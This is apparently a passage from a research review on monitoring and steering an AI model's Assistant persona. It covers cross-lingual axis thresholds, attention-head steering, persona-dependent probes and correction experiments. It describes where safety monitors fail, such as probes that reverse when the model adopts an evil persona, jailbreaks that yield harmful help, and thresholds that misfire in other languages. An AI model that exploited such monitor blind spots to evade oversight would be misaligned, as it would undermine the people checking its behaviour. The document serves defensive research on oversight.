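The projection is the easiest of these measurements to use, but it needs an axis and a threshold that fit every user. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated Lu and colleagues' extraction in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B, using machine translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaged 0.743. Axes from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

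Languages with more pages on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621. Its axis was also the longest, which means the default Assistant and the roles were furthest apart in Chinese.

Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's average default state in each language with the English threshold for activation capping. Only the English average was above the threshold, so a cap set there would alter the default state in all 30 other languages, and an alarm set there would probably go off in ordinary conversations.

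The projections may be low because the model is less Assistant-like in these languages, or because the language shifts every activation along the English axis, whichever persona is speaking. Suppose the English default is at 10 and English roles average 2. If the Swahili default is at 5 and Swahili roles average −3, both have moved down by 5 and the gap between them is still 8. If Swahili roles average 2 instead, the gap is only 3, so the Assistant is closer to the roles than it is in English.

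Yoo and colleagues have some evidence that the distance is smaller in languages with few web pages. When a jailbreak produced fully harmful replies, their distance from the default state was 0.057 of the typical activation length in these languages, compared with 0.080 in languages with many web pages. But this comparison covers only eight languages, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The team could avoid both problems by giving each language its own scale:

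r = ⟨h − m_R, m_A − m_R⟩ / ‖m_A − m_R‖²

Here m_A is the average activation for the Assistant in that language, and m_R is the average for fully played roles. The scale is 1 at the Assistant's average and 0 at the roles' average. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses a similar formula to score personality traits, but limits the score to between 0 and 1. A monitor should not do this, because replies far beyond the ordinary roles would then score 0, the same as the roles' average. The scale is harder to calibrate in languages with few web pages, where only 38% of the role-play responses were fully in character, compared with 82% in languages with many.

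Differences in direction between the languages' axes had only a small effect on steering, even though a push along the English axis moves an activation only 0.378 times as far along the Swahili axis. Yoo and colleagues tested steering in nine languages, including Swahili, on harmful requests combined with a persona jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant at the highest strength reduced the rate of clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When they steered away from the Assistant, the own-language axis produced more harmful help than the English axis, but only by 2.1 percentage points.

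What the axes share therefore seems to account for most of the effect. For this team, recalibrating the threshold is more urgent than replacing the vector. The results come mainly from one model, and no native speakers checked the translations. However, the differences between axes followed a similar pattern in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

Comparing averages doesn't show how many replies a cap would change. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the cap would leave the English default state unchanged, but this holds only for the average. If English replies are normally distributed with an average 0.2 standard deviations above the threshold, 42% of them fall below it, and the cap would change those. The team should plot the distributions of normal and drifted replies in each language, then set the threshold by the false-alarm rate it can accept.

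The other monitors depend less on a universal axis. Log odds compare the same reply under two descriptions, so the effect of the language on the reply largely cancels out. A recovery rate compares a conversation with its own starting point, which removes any constant shift. A cluster monitor trained on English would be affected most, since it might classify ordinary Swahili replies as a new persona.

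### Steering at particular attention heads

After a monitor detects a problem, the team has to correct the persona without making the text incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. A judge model scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. When the researchers steered the residual stream strongly, the answers became incoherent, and this happened sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it.

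Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, did not track coherence reliably either. Lu and colleagues checked activation capping mainly with benchmarks, so a team that adopts it should also read or score longer answers.

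Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream amplifies unrelated information, because every earlier layer has added to the stream, so they looked for where the trait first appears. In both models, the trait's direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and 14 in Llama), then stayed nearly constant.

An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of their contributions. Let cᵢ be the difference in head i's average contribution between responses with and without the trait. The score for each head is

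sᵢ = ⟨cᵢ, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H⟩

where H is the number of heads. A head scores highly if it contributes a lot in the direction of the total. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six traits. When the researchers set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with these three, the model expressed the traits in its prompt much less. Setting random heads to zero had no such effect.

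Steering only the three heads gave the best balance of trait control and coherence in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying a harmful trait, which this team would not want to do. Head steering was best in all six suppression tests. For humour in Llama, it scored 100 out of 100 for suppression with coherence at 80 or above, while steering the residual stream at the usual place scored 40.7.

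These heads could be detecting who is speaking from the context, as the inferred-identity account of personas would predict, or setting the value of a continuous factor. In earlier layers, the trait directions in neighbouring attention and feedforward steps were partly opposed, much like the cancellation Patrawala and colleagues found. After the key layer, these directions were nearly perpendicular, so there is no sign that later layers undo the trait. This evidence is only indirect, because it comes from averages rather than from tracking a disturbance.

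The method may be harder to apply to larger models, since Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also tested single traits and steered every token of each response, so we don't know whether steering these heads could restore the Assistant in a long conversation, or whether the effect would last after steering stopped. Steering the heads is still more promising than editing the weights, because all of Nadaf's edits failed.

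### Probes that change with the persona

A probe is useful as an alarm only if its reading means the same thing when the persona changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tests this for preferences. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to calculate how strongly each model preferred each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from the activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

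They next applied the probe to finished answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 matched harmless ones. With Gemma as the Assistant, the harmful answers scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the harmful answers scored 1.15 higher. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model still scored them lower, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain the reversal. But the scores reversed fully only in Gemma, and only when the probe read the model's reply. In the other tests, the gap shrank but didn't fully reverse.

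The probe therefore seems to measure what the current persona counts as good. If the team takes a high score to mean that a reply is acceptable, it may miss unacceptable replies just when the model adopts an evil persona.

Steering with the same vector also affects personas differently. It made Gemma's evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the Assistant was, although it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. A team that tests a vector only on the default persona could miss that it makes another persona more evil.

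The personas share some of this representation. A probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15. It also worked to some extent on characters fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B, but not at all on a sadistic persona fine-tuned into Qwen 3.5 122B. So a prompted villain may be a poor substitute for a fine-tuned one when the team tests its monitor. Gilg and colleagues also report no clear "persona-independent preference attractor", meaning a common set of preferences behind all the personas. They did not test whether a persona returns to its earlier state after being disturbed.

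Truth probes have a similar problem. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed finished conversations to a Gemma model and tracked its representation of true and false answers. In one conversation, the AI character discusses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The representation stayed roughly the same for general facts but reversed for questions related to the conversation. A truth probe could therefore pass a test on general facts while misclassifying the model's own claims.

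*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differs depending on which persona the model is prompted to adopt, and that these differences affect probes and steering. Researchers usually extract trait vectors from the default Assistant, so the vectors may be least reliable when the model has shifted to another persona. Calibrating each monitor on several personas would at least show how quickly it becomes less reliable as the model moves away from the Assistant.

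### Reading a persona and causing it

A probe can track a persona even when the directions it reads have little effect on the model's answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, had Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models called 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the truth probes' outputs also shifted towards "true". But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%.

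A probe at the position where the model gives its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. This can happen if the persona changes the truth reading and the answer separately, so that the reading predicts the answer without affecting it. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Ghosh used only linear probes, so a nonlinear representation of truth could still be involved.

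Experiments that measure how a persona shifts a truth probe also need to control for the kind of statement. Sturgeon and colleagues compared claims that people in the character's time believed with claims on the same topics that they did not believe, all of them false today. If a persona moves both kinds towards "true", the probe may be responding to the prompt's style. If it moves only the claims people believed at the time, the shift reflects what the character would endorse.

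When Gilg and colleagues added their preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and a random vector of the same length had no effect. This is compatible with Ghosh's result, because adding a vector tests whether it is enough to change behaviour, while removing a direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Gilg and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that track preferences, so removing one might change little.

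A direction that only tracks the persona can still be a good way for the team to detect it. To use the direction to correct the model's behavior, the team needs evidence that steering along it changes the persona more than steering along a random direction of the same length does. Removing the direction is a further test, and it matters most if the team hopes to eliminate the persona permanently.

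### Choosing a correction

The team can find out which correction works by copying a drifted conversation several times at the same point. All the copies then receive the same five neutral messages from the user, but the team treats each copy differently before the first reply:

- It leaves one copy unchanged.
- It steers one copy towards the Assistant for a single reply.
- It steers one copy equally hard in a random direction for a single reply.
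- It rewrites the model's earlier replies in one copy in the Assistant's manner, without steering.

If the unchanged copy recovers, the neutral messages are enough and the team may not need to intervene. If a single steered reply has a lasting effect and the random push does not, a brief correction is enough, whether the effect comes from a basin or from the new reply in the transcript. If the persona drifts back when steering stops, the team needs a permanent cap or a change to whatever in the context is sustaining the drift. The copy with rewritten replies would show whether changing the context is enough.

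The team should repeat this with many conversations and report how many recover, as well as the average position. If all recover halfway, stronger steering might help, but if only half recover, the team needs to find out how those conversations differ from the rest. The team should also test behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to help with a fake passport, because steering along the axis raises the projection whether or not it restores the Assistant.
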